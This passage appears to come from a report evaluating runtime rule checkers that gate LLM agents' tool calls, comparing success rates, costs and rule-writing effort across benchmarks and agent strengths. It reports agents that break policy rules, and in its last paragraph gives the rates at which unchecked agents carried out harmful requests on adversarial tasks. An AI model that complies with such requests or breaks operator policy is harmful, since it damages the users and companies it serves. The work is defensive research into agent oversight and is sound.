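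An agent may also fail to finish a task after a correct rejection. Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of retail tasks without a checker and 35.1% with Agent Behavioral Contracts. The Soteria paper doesn't separate the tasks lost to false blocks from those in which the agent found no permitted alternative. Correcting the rules would reduce false blocks, while clearer rejection messages or a verified plan would help the agent find a permitted alternative.

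A gate can lead an agent to revised actions that fail, though it doesn't always do so. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of agents' attempted actions that failed in the household simulation, for example because a precondition wasn't met. With the forecasting gate, this share rose from 6.1% to 12.7% for GPT-5.6-Terra but fell from 21.8% to 17.0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Delay and computation depend mainly on whether the checker calls a language model. Code can check a rule in milliseconds, whereas the forecasting gate raised token use more than sixfold on office tasks. When agents could choose whether to request a forecast, token use on those tasks still roughly doubled, from about 135,000 to 288,000. On household tasks, agents seldom requested one, and token use rose by only 2%.

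Cost per attempt can also be misleading if many attempts fail. Dividing the average cost of a task by the safe success rate gives the cost of each safely completed task. For Opus 4.6, the results are:

| Test | No checker | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| τ²-bench retail | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon file and document tasks | $8.36 | $2.32 |

Soteria raised the cost of each attempt on retail tasks but lowered the cost of each safe success. These costs include only payments for model use. They exclude the cost of repairing damage from unsafe runs, which would favour Soteria, and the cost of people's time to write the rules, which would count against it.

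Soteria's developers spent a few hours on the rules for each benchmark, mostly reading the policy and checking rules that a language model had drafted. The final sets contained 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for the file and document tasks. A benchmark's policy is short and stays the same, so these hours are a poor guide to the work of keeping a company's rules up to date.

Language models may reduce the labour of writing rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the written policy. A Qwen3-8B agent safely completed 42.1% of tasks with these rules, the same as with the hand-written ones. The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones and tended to include unnecessary checks. The test covered one small agent in one domain, and because it used ordinary tasks, it might not reveal a missing rule against a rare attack.

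Finally, a company may have to leave some tasks out of the service because no rule or model covers them. Reddy and colleagues' gates work only when code can make the decision from the database and the proposed call, so they can't resolve ambiguous policies or legal questions. If the company allows only actions that its rules explicitly permit, the agent also can't do any task the rules omit. Benchmark results don't reflect these exclusions, because researchers choose the tasks before they measure success. A company could estimate their extent by counting how many past requests fall outside its rules.

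### Weak and strong agents with the same checker

If stronger agents break fewer rules, a checker should have less to prevent. Four checkers have results for agents of different strength. The figures for Agent-C and Soteria are safe success rates, and those for the other two are ordinary success rates.

| Checker and test | Agent | Without checker | With checker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
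| Agent-C, retail | Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 30.8 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 27.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 2.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 3.9 |
| Airline gates | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 |
| FORGE, airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 14.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 7.5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | −1.5 |
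| Soteria, retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 20.2% | 35.1% | 14.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% | 43.9 |

Agent-C's gain was much smaller with the closed models. Their lack of token-level control explains only a small part of the gap, since Qwen3-8B still gained 25.2 points without it. The stronger agents had fewer violations to correct because they already followed the rules in more than 90% of ordinary retail tasks.

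The airline gates show why the gain doesn't always shrink with a stronger agent. They rejected at least one call in 83 of GPT-4o-mini's 250 runs and in 43 of GPT-5.2's. But in the tasks where a gate fired, success rose by 19.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 33.3 for GPT-5.2. The stronger agent needed the gates less often but apparently made better use of a rejection, so the overall gains were nearly the same.

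Soteria's gain was larger for Opus 4.6, the stronger agent, than for GPT-5.4-mini, mostly because it helped Opus complete many more tasks. Without a checker, each agent completed 7.0% of retail tasks in a way that broke a rule, so removing those violations could add at most 7.0 points for either one. The rest of the gain came from completing more tasks, which added 7.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 36.9 for Opus. Opus seems to have been much better at carrying out a verified plan, although its low reasoning setting may have made the plan unusually helpful.

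None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. The results for ordinary tasks suggest that simple rule checks will add less to task success as agents improve, especially where the agent already does well. They are much weaker evidence about hostile users. In Kamath and colleagues' 17 adversarial retail tasks, agents without a checker carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time for Sonnet 4.5, 13.7% to 22.9% for the three Qwen models and 3.9% for GPT-5. Agent-C reduced all of these rates to zero. The largest reduction was therefore for Sonnet 4.5, which also had the highest success rate on ordinary retail tasks.
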